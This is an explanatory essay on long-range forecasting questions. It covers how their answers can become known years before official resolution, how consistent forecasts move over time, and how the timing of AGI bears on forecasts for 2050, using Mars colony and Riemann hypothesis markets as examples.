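# Long-Range Forecasting Questions Whose Answers Become Known Before They Resolve

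## Stated resolution dates and the earlier dates when answers become known

A long-range forecasting question specifies in advance how people will decide the answer to something decades away, such as whether an event will happen before 2050 or how large the world economy will be in 2100. Forecasters give probabilities for such questions, and on some platforms they bet on them. The date in the question is the latest the official answer can come, but informed people may know the answer years earlier. This gap affects what a forecast means, what it is worth to the forecaster, and when anyone can check it.

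Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, has listed one of these questions, about a human colony on Mars, since 27 June 2025. According to Octagon AI, a site that tracks Kalshi's markets, the answer is Yes if a self-sufficient colony of at least ten people lives on Mars for at least one Earth year before 1 January 2050 and listed news and space organisations confirm it. Trading ends early if that happens. Otherwise it runs to the last minute of 2049, and the contract expires on 8 January 2050. The last trade in an April 2026 snapshot was at 16 cents. In June 2026 buyers bid about 18 cents and sellers asked about 22.

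### Questions, contracts and probabilities

A forecasting question needs wording precise enough that people can agree, before and after the event, on what counts as each answer. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and says a better one would ask about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. The written resolution criteria decide the answer, even when they differ from what a casual reader would assume. For example, a Mars base of forty people who live on food from Earth would be a historic achievement, but Kalshi's question about Mars would still resolve to No.

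A prediction market lets people trade on the answer. On Kalshi, a trader buys the Yes or No side of a contract. When the outcome is official, Kalshi pays $1.00 per contract to the side that was right and nothing to the other. Someone who thinks the colony has a 30% chance expects a Yes contract to pay 30 cents on average, so they have a reason to buy at 22 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% has a reason to sell at 18 cents. These trades push the price towards a level where neither group wants to keep trading, which is why people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of about 20%.

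Forecasters on Metaculus each submit a probability, and the site publishes the median as the community prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. If three people have just submitted 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is 60%. Forecasters compete for scores, rankings and sometimes prize money, but do not bet.

A market price is only a rough guide to probability. In the April snapshot of the Mars contract, a Yes cost 19 cents and a No cost 84 cents. Buying No at 84 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 16 cents, so a trader who put the probability between 16% and 19% could not expect to profit from buying either. The market was also thin, with only 2,200 contracts traded in total and at most $2,200 in payouts at stake.

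*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) collects several more basic reasons from earlier research to be careful about reading prices as probabilities. The economist Charles Manski showed that a price does not determine the traders' average belief when they differ in their beliefs or appetite for risk. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that the match between prices and actual frequencies varies with the time left to settlement. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found a similar pattern in 23 million Kalshi sports trades, where prices matched frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but departed from them sharply near the end. Those contracts cover single games, and nobody has comparable data on 24-year contracts because none on Kalshi has existed for that long. The interest that a trader earns or forgoes while waiting also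 distorts the price of such a long contract.

Once the outcome is official, a platform can score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 20% for the Mars colony would score 0.04 if the answer turned out to be No. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is also proper, and the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

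### Three dates

"Resolves in 2050" can run together three things that need separate names:

- The *stated resolution date* is the latest date on which a question is due for settlement under its own rules.
- The *reveal date* is the date by which informed observers are nearly certain of the answer, official or not.
- *Settlement* is the act of declaring the answer official and paying or scoring the forecasters.

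In election markets, the reveal date, the settlement date and the stated resolution date can all differ. Kalshi has contracts on which party will win the office of attorney general in a given US state. Under the original terms, which appear in Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025), the Yes side won if the named party's candidate was sworn in, and the latest expiration date was one year after the election. Suppose a state votes in early November, news organisations call the race that night, and the winner takes the oath in mid-January. The reveal date is in November, settlement comes in January, and the stated resolution date is the following November. For about ten weeks, holders of the winning side have contracts that are almost sure to pay a dollar each, but they cannot collect the money. Kalshi's traders asked for faster payment,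 and in October 2025 the exchange amended the terms to let media calls trigger settlement sooner.

It is fair to call an election result "nearly certain" on election night. According to Kalshi's filing, the Associated Press made more than 5,000 correct calls in 2024 and no consequential error. But a reveal date is always imprecise, because it depends on who counts as informed and on whether "nearly certain" means 95% or 99.9%, and no official announces it. Observers can also be wrong, and Metaculus allows for questions that resolve on an early election call to resolve again if the final count contradicts it.

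Unlike the stated date, the reveal date also can't be looked up beforehand. The Mars contract expires on 8 January 2050, but its reveal date might fall in 2041 or 2048, and a forecaster can only guess at a range of dates. The settlement date is uncertain too. Metaculus warns that the resolution date it lists for a question is often "nothing more than an approximation". It also says that on questions about when something will happen, it may award points some time after the event, once the evidence is conclusive.

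### Deadline questions

How early an answer can become known depends heavily on the form of the question. The Mars contract is a deadline question, which is about whether an event will happen before a given date. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a similar example, whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve Yes as soon as someone lands, but it can't resolve No until 2030. A Yes is also permanent, so if a Mars colony met Kalshi's conditions in 2041 and collapsed in 2044, the answer would remain Yes.

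The reverse holds for questions about whether something will last. Metaculus asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. A single reading of 5% or lower was enough to establish a No early, but a Yes could not be known until the end of the period.

The Mars contract is an exception to the rule that No comes last. For a Yes, ten people must have lived on the planet for a year before 2050 begins, so on the natural reading they must be there by 1 January 2049. If they are not, the answer is No a year before the deadline. With rockets anything like today's, the voyage takes more than half a year and good launch windows come about every 26 months, so observers could be sure of a No at some point in 2048. Strong evidence could arrive even earlier. In October 2025, the Metaculus community's median date for the first human landing on Mars was January 2044, according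 to the page for Kostas's question *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (2022). A landing at that date would leave five years to get from the first crew to a colony that can sustain itself. If 2044 passed without any landing, holders of No would have good reason for confidence years before Kalshi could pay them.

Solflare, a crypto wallet that gives access to prediction markets, listed *Will the world pass 2 degrees Celsius over pre-industrial levels before 2050?* at 80% in March 2026. The answer is Yes if the global average for any calendar year before 2050 is at least 2.0°C above the 1850–1900 average, according to at least two of four named climate agencies. The question can therefore resolve Yes after the agencies publish their figures for any year before 2050, but it can't resolve No until they publish the figures for 2049.

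In deadline questions, the probability also indicates when the answer is likely to become known. If the warming question's 80% is right, a Yes is likely and would probably come before the final year. The Mars contract, at about 20%, has about an 80% chance of ending as a No, and a No becomes official only at the deadline, even if observers have long been sure of it.

### State-at-a-date questions

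A state-at-a-date question is about how things stand on a given date, regardless of what happened before then. Metaculus' *What will be the population living on Mars in 2050?* (2022) takes this form, unlike the Kalshi contract on nearly the same subject. In August 2025, the median forecast of its 115 forecasters was about three people. They gave a 33.5% chance that nobody would be living there and a 25% chance that more than 45 people would.

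Metaculus forecasters put the chance of somebody living on Mars in 2050 at about two in three, while Kalshi's traders put the chance of a colony before 2050 at about one in five. These figures are compatible because the two questions have different criteria. A dozen researchers who arrived in the autumn of 2049 and lived on supplies from Earth would count towards the population on Metaculus but would not count as a colony on Kalshi. A colony that thrived in the 2030s but was empty by 2050 would meet Kalshi's criteria but not Metaculus's.

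That second case is why the answers to state-at-a-date questions become known late. News in 2040 that a thousand people live on Mars would settle the Kalshi contract if the colony met the other conditions, but the population in 2050 would still be uncertain because the colonists could leave, die or have children. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a project that began in 2022, contains many questions of this kind. Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the values of 30 measures, including the world's stock of nuclear warheads and life expectancy in the G7 countries, in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Even if a treaty eliminated all nuclear warheads in 2040, governments could rebuild them by 2052.

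An answer can become known early only if nothing could plausibly reverse the situation in the time left. If no crew were on Mars or on its way at the end of 2049, forecasters could already be fairly sure that the population would be low for much of 2050. Questions also often resolve after the date they ask about, because someone has to count and publish the result. Metaculus schedules its Mars population question to resolve in June 2051.

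### Judgement questions

A judgement question is one that people settle using later evidence or the conclusions of later experts. An example is whether a past estimate of some risk was right. The events may already be over, as with the origin of a pandemic, and the answer becomes known when the evidence emerges.

In Manifold's play-money market *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, traders bet on whether leading AI researchers and leading AI systems will say that they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. Manifold lists the market under 2050, but it resolves one year after Metaculus resolves its own question on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If Metaculus resolved that question in 2031, the market would resolve in 2032. If no AGI meeting the Metaculus criteria exists by 2050, the market is void. The 35% it showed in October 2025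 is therefore best read as conditional on AGI arriving by 2050.

The market's creator intends to ask three leading AI systems, then check their replies against what human experts are writing. Traders have to forecast the result of that procedure as well as the underlying fact, because the judges could reject a plan that safety researchers found convincing. Metaculus does something similar for some of its most important questions, naming a person or small council to decide the resolution. This reduces the risk that a question ends without an answer, but it does not make the answer knowable any sooner.

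### Why AGI matters to these dates

AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary between questions. Forecasters expect it, more often than any other event, to bring distant answers forward. The answers to questions about 2050 tend to depend on how fast people can do research, engineering and administration. If machines could do that work in large numbers and at high speed, decades of progress might take years, and the answer to a deadline question about a Mars colony or a cure could become Yes well before the deadline. Capable AI might also examine evidence better than today's experts, which would allow judgement questions to be answered sooner. In July 2026 the Metaculus community expected about 28 months to pass between a "weak" AGI, which has to meet a lower standard, and the first superintelligent AI, although the middle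 half of its distribution ran from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions with dates set relative to the arrival of AGI, which, according to the series introduction, "could trigger radical changes". Many forecasters expect AGI well before 2050. If they are right, the most informative years for a large share of the questions that now carry that date will come long before those questions resolve.

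## How uncertainty about a distant question shrinks over time

A 20% forecast for an event before 2050 will end up at 0% or 100%. It may get there through hundreds of small changes, one jump in the 2030s, or a slow slide towards zero while nothing happens. No general rule determines the path. But if a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, the expected change is always zero, and the expected total size of the changes, measured by summing their squares, depends only on the starting probability. Forecasters can use these two results to estimate how much of the uncertainty will be gone by a given year.

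### Why the average change must be zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a Mars colony before 2050 a 20% chance today, but expects that after another year of news she will, on average, give it 25%. She then already has grounds for saying 25%. To be consistent, her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In symbols, with E for the expected value given everything known so far:

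E[next forecast | forecasts so far] = current forecast

*Beliefs Across Time*, a set of lecture notes by Denain and Steinhardt, illustrates this with rain. Every Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Friday. She then watches a television forecast, which moves her to 60% in half of the weeks and to 40% in the other half. Her forecasts are consistent because 60% and 40% average to 50%. If she had said 55% on Mondays, at least one of her numbers would be wrong.

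The rule applies only to the average change, so the likely direction of a change can still be predictable. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their probability has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

The martingale property also limits the chance a forecaster should give to a large rise in their own probability. Carlsmith points out that nobody should give more than a one-in-two chance to their probability ever doubling, or more than a one-in-ten chance to it growing tenfold. Someone at 20% should therefore give at most about a 22% chance (0.20 / 0.90) to ever reaching 90%.

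All of this assumes that forecasters trust their future judgment. Carlsmith gives the exception of a person who is afraid of flying and knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They have no reason to raise their estimate in advance, because the change will come from fear, not evidence.

### How much a forecast should move in total

Call the successive forecasts p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, ending at 1 or 0 when the answer becomes known. The overall change from p₀ to the end is the sum of the individual changes. Squaring that sum gives the square of each change, plus products of pairs of changes. The products average zero, because the later change in each pair averages zero whatever the earlier one was. The expected sum of the squared changes therefore equals the expected square of the overall change. With probability p₀ the forecast ends 1 − p₀ higher than it began,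 and with probability 1 − p₀ it ends p₀ lower:

p₀(1 − p₀)² + (1 − p₀)p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀)

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. A 20% forecast has an uncertainty of 0.16. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that this is also the Brier score an honest forecaster at 20% should expect.

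A small example from Augenblick and Rabin makes the result easy to check. Someone will toss two fair coins in turn, and the question is whether both will land heads. The starting forecast is 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a squared change of 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty.

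Augenblick and Rabin prove that the result also holds between any two dates, even if nobody knows the answer by the second date. The expected sum of squared changes over that period equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Uncertainty can still rise, as when good news moves a forecast from 20% to 50% and p(1 − p) goes from 0.16 to 0.25, but a consistent forecaster must expect the falls in other cases to outweigh such increases.

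A forecast that moves in smaller steps needs more of them to reach certainty. In *You should update by ±1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a post about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, Thomas Kwa considers a forecast that moves one percentage point at a time. The square of each step is 0.0001, so a forecast starting at 20% needs an average of 1,600 steps to reach 0% or 100%. Over 24 years, that is more than one step a week. With five-point steps, it needs an average of 64.

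### A 2050 question that is mostly answered by 2032

Suppose that forecasters will learn by the start of 2032 whether some technology essential to a Mars colony works. If it does, they will put the colony at 90%. If it does not, they will put it at 5%. Today they are at 20%, and the martingale property determines how likely they must think each result is. If q is the chance of good news, then

0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.20

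which gives q = 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. Anyone who gives the good news a 30% chance, and accepts the 90% and 5%, should be at 30.5% today and not at 20%.

The uncertainty will be 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 after good news and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 after bad news. Weighted by the chance of each, the average is 0.055, down from 0.16 now, so about 66% of the uncertainty is expected to be gone 18 years before the deadline. The average squared change in the forecast gives the same answer. With an 18% chance of a 70-point rise and an 82% chance of a 15-point fall, it is 0.105, which is 66% of 0.16.

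The calculation shows how much forecasters should expect to learn by a given date. It doesn't show that the reveal date will be in 2032, because forecasts of 90% and 5% still leave some doubt. Most of the learning can happen well before the reveal date.

### What silence should do to a forecast

Many deadline questions have no such scheduled test. For example, an event might give no warning and have the same chance of happening in each year from the start of 2026 to the start of 2050. If the chance over the whole 24 years is 20%, the chance in each year is about 0.93%. As years pass without the event, it has less time left to happen, so the forecast should fall.

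The formula follows from the chance of continued silence. Let T be the length of the window and t the time already gone. The chance of no event in the whole window is 1 − p₀. Because every year is alike, the chance of no event in the remaining T − t years is (1 − p₀) raised to the power (T − t)/T. The forecast after t years without the event is therefore

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p₀)^((T − t)/T)

For the 20% forecast, this gives 15.4% at the start of 2032, 10.6% at the halfway point in 2038, 5.4% in 2044 and 0.9% in 2049.

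This predictable decline is consistent with the martingale property because the formula covers only the case in which the event has not happened. In the first year, there is a 99.07% chance that the event does not happen, which lowers the forecast by about three quarters of a point, to 19.25%, and a 0.93% chance that it does, which raises the forecast by 80 points. Weighted by their chances, the two changes cancel. Over the first half of the window, there is a 10.6% chance that the forecast rises to 100% and an 89.4% chance that it falls to 10.6%, so the average is still 20%.

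Nearly all of the expected movement comes from the jump. Over 24 quiet years, the squares of the yearly changes add up to 0.0017, about 1% of the 0.16 the forecaster should expect on average. A reply to Kwa's post makes a similar point. If a 50% risk were spread evenly over ten years and gave no warning, a typical weekly change would be about a tenth of a percentage point. A chart of this forecast would look almost flat even if the forecaster were updating correctly.

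The 10.6% changes little under other assumptions, as long as the chance is spread fairly evenly over the window. If the 20% is divided equally among the 24 years, the halfway forecast is 11.1%. Sempere and Lawsen also use Laplace's rule, under which the yearly chance is unknown and each year without the event is some evidence that it is low. Under this rule, an event that had not happened in 95 earlier years would have a 20% chance of happening in the next 24. After 12 more years without it, the chance for the remaining 12 years would be 10%.

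The halfway forecast is very different if the chance is concentrated late in the window, as it might be for a Mars colony, which nobody can found before the first crew lands. If only 2 of the 20 percentage points belong to the years before 2038, and no colony has been founded by then, the forecast should fall only to 18/98, or about 18.4%. A Mars forecast that has barely moved by 2038 might therefore be either out of date or correct.

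A forecast can also rise because expected news doesn't come. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see an all-clear sign a mile downstream. If they pass that point without seeing the sign, the risk rises to 10%, although they will probably survive. Some risks that depend on AGI arriving first could follow this pattern.

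People find these adjustments hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked 61 students about situations such as waiting for a late bus. The bus has a 60% chance of still running and, if so, is equally likely to come in any five-minute slot of the next half hour. The chance that it will come at all should fall to 56% after 5 minutes without a bus, 43% after 15 and 20% after 25. No student got a full set of numbers right. Most sensed that the chance should fall, but 19 of the 61 kept it constant. In a similar problem, one student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Forecasters on public platforms have more practice than these students, but when a question produces no news, they have little reason to return and lower an old forecast.

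Scoring rules can also distort how forecasts fall as a deadline approaches. Sempere and Lawsen looked at a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021. Starting from 66% with 182 days to go, the formula gives about 42% halfway through. The crowd's forecasts followed a very different path and were too high early on, as the site's scoring rule encouraged.

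### How much real forecasts move

The result about squared changes gives a way to test forecasts without knowing the answer, which is useful for questions about 2050. If forecasters keep changing their forecasts a lot without becoming more certain, they are probably reacting to noise. Something else is probably wrong if, across many questions, they become very confident while hardly changing their forecasts.

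Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half. Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved only 4.6% too much across more than 286,000 sports events, and only 1.2% too much after very small trades were removed.

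Small trades matter even more in a thin market like the Mars contract. If its last traded price bounces between the 18-cent bid and the 22-cent ask, each bounce adds 0.0016 to the sum of squared changes. A hundred bounces would add up to the whole 0.16, even if no one had learned anything about Mars.

A single long-range question provides little data for the test. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only on data with a total squared movement of at least 3. About 19 questions starting at 20%, each followed until its answer was known, would produce that much on average. One price history can reveal only extreme behaviour. If a forecast that starts at 20% is consistent, the chance that its squared changes ever add up to 3.2 or more is at most 5%. Repeated large swings are a clearer sign of inconsistency. Denain and Steinhardt calculate that a consistent forecast has less than a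 one-in-a-million chance of crossing between 20% and 80% ten or more times.

None of this evidence covers forecasts that run for decades. The closest guide may be *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), which found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most weeks bring only weak evidence about 2050. If the same pattern holds, forecasters will revise long-range forecasts too much after ordinary news and too little after decisive news.

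### Early news and late news

Two questions with the same probability and deadline can lose their uncertainty at very different times. In *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares a bet on global warming with a bet on a distant election. In the global warming bet, one trader expects 0.05 degrees of warming a year and buys Yes at 50 cents on temperatures rising by at least 2 degrees between 2021 and 2121. Another expects 0.01 degrees a year and buys No. If the world warms by 0.05 degrees a year for ten years, other people become more confident and Yes might rise to 80 cents. The first trader can then sell for a 30-cent profit, 90 years before the bet ends.

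The second bet is on which party will win the US presidential election of 2100. Demographic change might help one party over the decades, and a party might collapse. But Alexander expects most of the evidence to come in 2099, when people know who the candidates are and how they are polling. A trader who is right in the 2020s has almost no chance of living to see the price move in their favour. Alexander concludes that questions where nearly all the news comes in the far future "are a bad match for prediction markets".

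Research on polls suggests that even 2099 may be too early. Erikson and Wlezien's *The Timeline of Presidential Elections* uses nearly two thousand national polls from the US elections of 1952 to 2008. Polls from the beginning of the election year had virtually no predictive power, but voters' preferences had become clearer by mid-April. The timing depends on the political system. *The Timeline of Elections* (AJPS, 2015), which compares 45 countries, reports that 200 days before the vote, predictions from polls had a typical error of about 6 percentage points in presidential elections and 4 in parliamentary ones. The difference between the two had almost disappeared by election day. On the scale of a 74-year bet, though, both kinds of election are late-news questions.

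The arithmetic of uncertainty makes Alexander's argument more exact. If the market price follows the probabilities in the Mars question, it will move from 20 cents to either 90 or 5 cents by 2032. A trader thinks the true chance of a colony is 30%, but agrees with the market about how likely the news would be if the colony were coming and if it were not. She therefore puts the chance of good news at about 25% and expects an average price of 26.6 cents in 2032. Her expected gain of 6.6 cents is 66% of the 10 cents by which she thinks the market is wrong, and 66% of the uncertainty also disappears by 2032. These two shares are always equal under these assumptions, if interest and trading costs are left out.

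Suppose the 2100 election stands at 50%, and that everything people learn before 2099 will move it to either 55% or 45%. The squared change is 0.0025, which is 1% of the starting uncertainty of 0.25. A trader who believes the right probability is 60% can expect to gain a tenth of a cent by 2099, and has to wait until the election itself to collect the rest.

A forecast need not be near 50% just because much can still happen. Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, argued that when an election is very uncertain, its forecast should be close to 50% and move little. *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (2019) disputes this as a general rule and argues that forecasts are martingales whenever the forecaster updates them consistently. For a close race between two parties, 50% is a sensible starting point. But a Mars colony needs many things to go right, so a forecaster can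 be very unsure about the next 24 years and still be consistent at 20%. Taleb's point about movement holds for late-news questions, because a forecast should move little while there is little to learn.

A market can also contribute less when the relevant news arrives late. If nobody in the 2020s can know much about the election of 2100, a market has little information to gather, and a price near 50% may be as good as any forecast. But an unjustified price of 70% could persist, because no news will arrive for decades to correct it and traders would earn little by doing so.

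Alexander notes that for most real questions, some news arrives early and some arrives late. A new temperature reading every year provides evidence on the 2°C question. Rocket tests, landings and perhaps a first crew should provide evidence on the Mars contract long before 2050. The question about Mars's population in 2050 depends on the same events, but more of its uncertainty will last until it resolves.

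## What the arrival of AGI would settle about 2050, and what it would leave open

Someone who thinks AGI could arrive in 2029, in 2045 or after 2050 has, in effect, a separate forecast for 2050 in each case. The single probability she publishes is the average of these forecasts. Comparing them shows how much she would learn about 2050 from the date of AGI alone, which can be surprisingly little.

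### Splitting a forecast by the date of AGI

Let Y stand for a Yes answer. Divide the future into periods in which AGI might arrive, with no gaps or overlaps, and count "never" as part of the last one. Then

P(Y) = Σ P(AGI in period) × P(Y | AGI in that period)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means the sum over the periods. In an invented example, a forecaster is asked whether people will land on a moon of Jupiter before 2050, and thinks early AGI would help a lot.

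| When AGI arrives | Chance of this | Chance of a landing in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2032 | 60% | 35% | 21 points |
| 2033–2049 | 25% | 15% | 3.75 points |
| Later or never | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |

The contributions add up to 25.5%, which is her forecast. Its uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), is 0.190. If she learns only the period in which AGI will arrive, her forecast will move to 35%, 15% or 5%. The remaining uncertainty, weighted by the chance of each case, averages 0.1755, only about 8% less than before. In the most likely case, early AGI, she becomes less certain, because 35% is closer to an even chance than 25.5% is.

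The share of uncertainty removed stays modest under more extreme assumptions. If a landing were impossible without AGI by 2032, its chance with AGI by then would have to be 42.5% to keep the overall chance at 25.5%. Learning the period in which AGI arrives would then remove about 23% of the uncertainty.

Most of the remaining uncertainty depends on what happens after AGI. Suppose it arrives by 2032, and a few years later it is clear whether machines are transforming heavy industry or mostly doing office work. The forecaster gives the first outcome a 40% chance and the second 60%. She would put the chance of the landing at 80% in the first case and 5% in the second, for a weighted average of 35%, which matches her forecast. Learning which outcome occurred would remove about 43% of her original uncertainty, more than five times as much as learning the date of AGI.

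The arrival of AGI and the answer becoming known are therefore separate events. An announcement of AGI in 2031 would raise this forecaster's estimate by 9.5 points, but the reveal date would be the day a crew landed, or the day it became too late for one to set out.

A large survey of US economic forecasts, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), has the same structure. It asked economists, AI professionals, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) about the economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave overall forecasts first, then one set for each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because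 they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) puts the share of variance between scenarios at 5.2%. That figure concerns economic quantities and AI progress by 2030, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 8% in the example, but it supports the same conclusion.

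The conditional probability of 35% is the right number for forecasting a landing if AGI comes early, but it doesn't measure how much AGI would do to cause one. Worlds with early AGI may also differ in other ways, such as having more investment in technology or fewer wars. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory need not be its fault. The paper also reports that AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

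### Where forecasts of AGI stand

To use the formula, a forecaster has to say what counts as AGI, and the best-known forecasts use quite different milestones.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

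Metaculus also has two levels. Its "weakly general" system has to pass tests that are well short of full human ability. For its "general" system, the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* include reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who can exchange text, images and audio try to tell the machine from a person. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that this standard is too strict because it includes robotics, which an AI doesn't need for remote office work, and too loose because it doesn't require carrying out long projects or having new scientific insights. Manifold's *AGI When?* uses only an adversarial Turing test.

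The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition based on professional work. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question is also a judgement question, because it asks when more than half of the institute's panel will agree that such a system exists.

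| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Mid-2026 | Median September 2027; middle half September 2026 to November 2029 |
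| Metaculus | General AI | Mid-2026 | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Manifold | Adversarial Turing test | December 2025 | Expected year 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

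The definitions explain only some of the spread. The institute's experts expect that a system that does office work better than most professionals will not arrive until about 2050, if it comes this century. Lifland and colleagues think a stronger system has a substantial chance of arriving before 2028.

The dates of the forecasts matter too. In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues say this is their main reason for moving their dates earlier. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Every other forecast in the table was made before METR's estimate, so none of them reflects it.

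The choice of AGI forecast can change a 2050 forecast a great deal. The 60% for AGI by 2032 in the Jupiter example is close to what Metaculus' figures for general AI imply. The forecasts of the institute's experts imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Someone with dates like theirs might put 10% on the first period, 30% on the second and 60% on the third. If that person held the same views about what follows AGI, they would give the Jupiter landing 11% instead of 25.5%. The two forecasters would disagree only about AI, though a reader comparing their forecasts might think they disagree about spaceflight.

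### A proof that forecasters expected around 2059

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. It is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. In November 2025, the median forecast from 21 forecasters on Metaculus was that someone would solve it in December 2059.

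The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude contributed a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof. In an announcement on the Lean community's blog, reproduced in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that it was correct.

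For questions about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, the reveal date was therefore about 21 November 2026. Settlement can take longer. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked a full explanation for human readers and recognition from the Clay Institute. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 86% to "no proof", 8% to a collaboration between people and AI, and 3% each to people alone and AI alone. The collaboration now looks like the right answer, but the market requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, and the proof has yet to be published in one.

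The answer to another market, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, also became clear early, this time because somebody other than OpenAI published a proof first. The market had stood at 5% in December 2025 and 3% in April 2026. A No on a deadline question usually isn't certain until the deadline, but this one was clear about six weeks earlier.

Prices and medians gave little warning. A related Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), asks when an AI working independently will solve a Millennium problem and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. It opened in October 2024 and is scheduled to resolve in 2070. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025 and had moved later, to June 2035, by November 2025. The Riemann proof probably won't count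 for this question because Alpöge took part in the search. But a broader question, about when anyone would solve the next Millennium problem, had a median of September 2031, and forecasters saw only a one-in-four chance of a solution before October 2028. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

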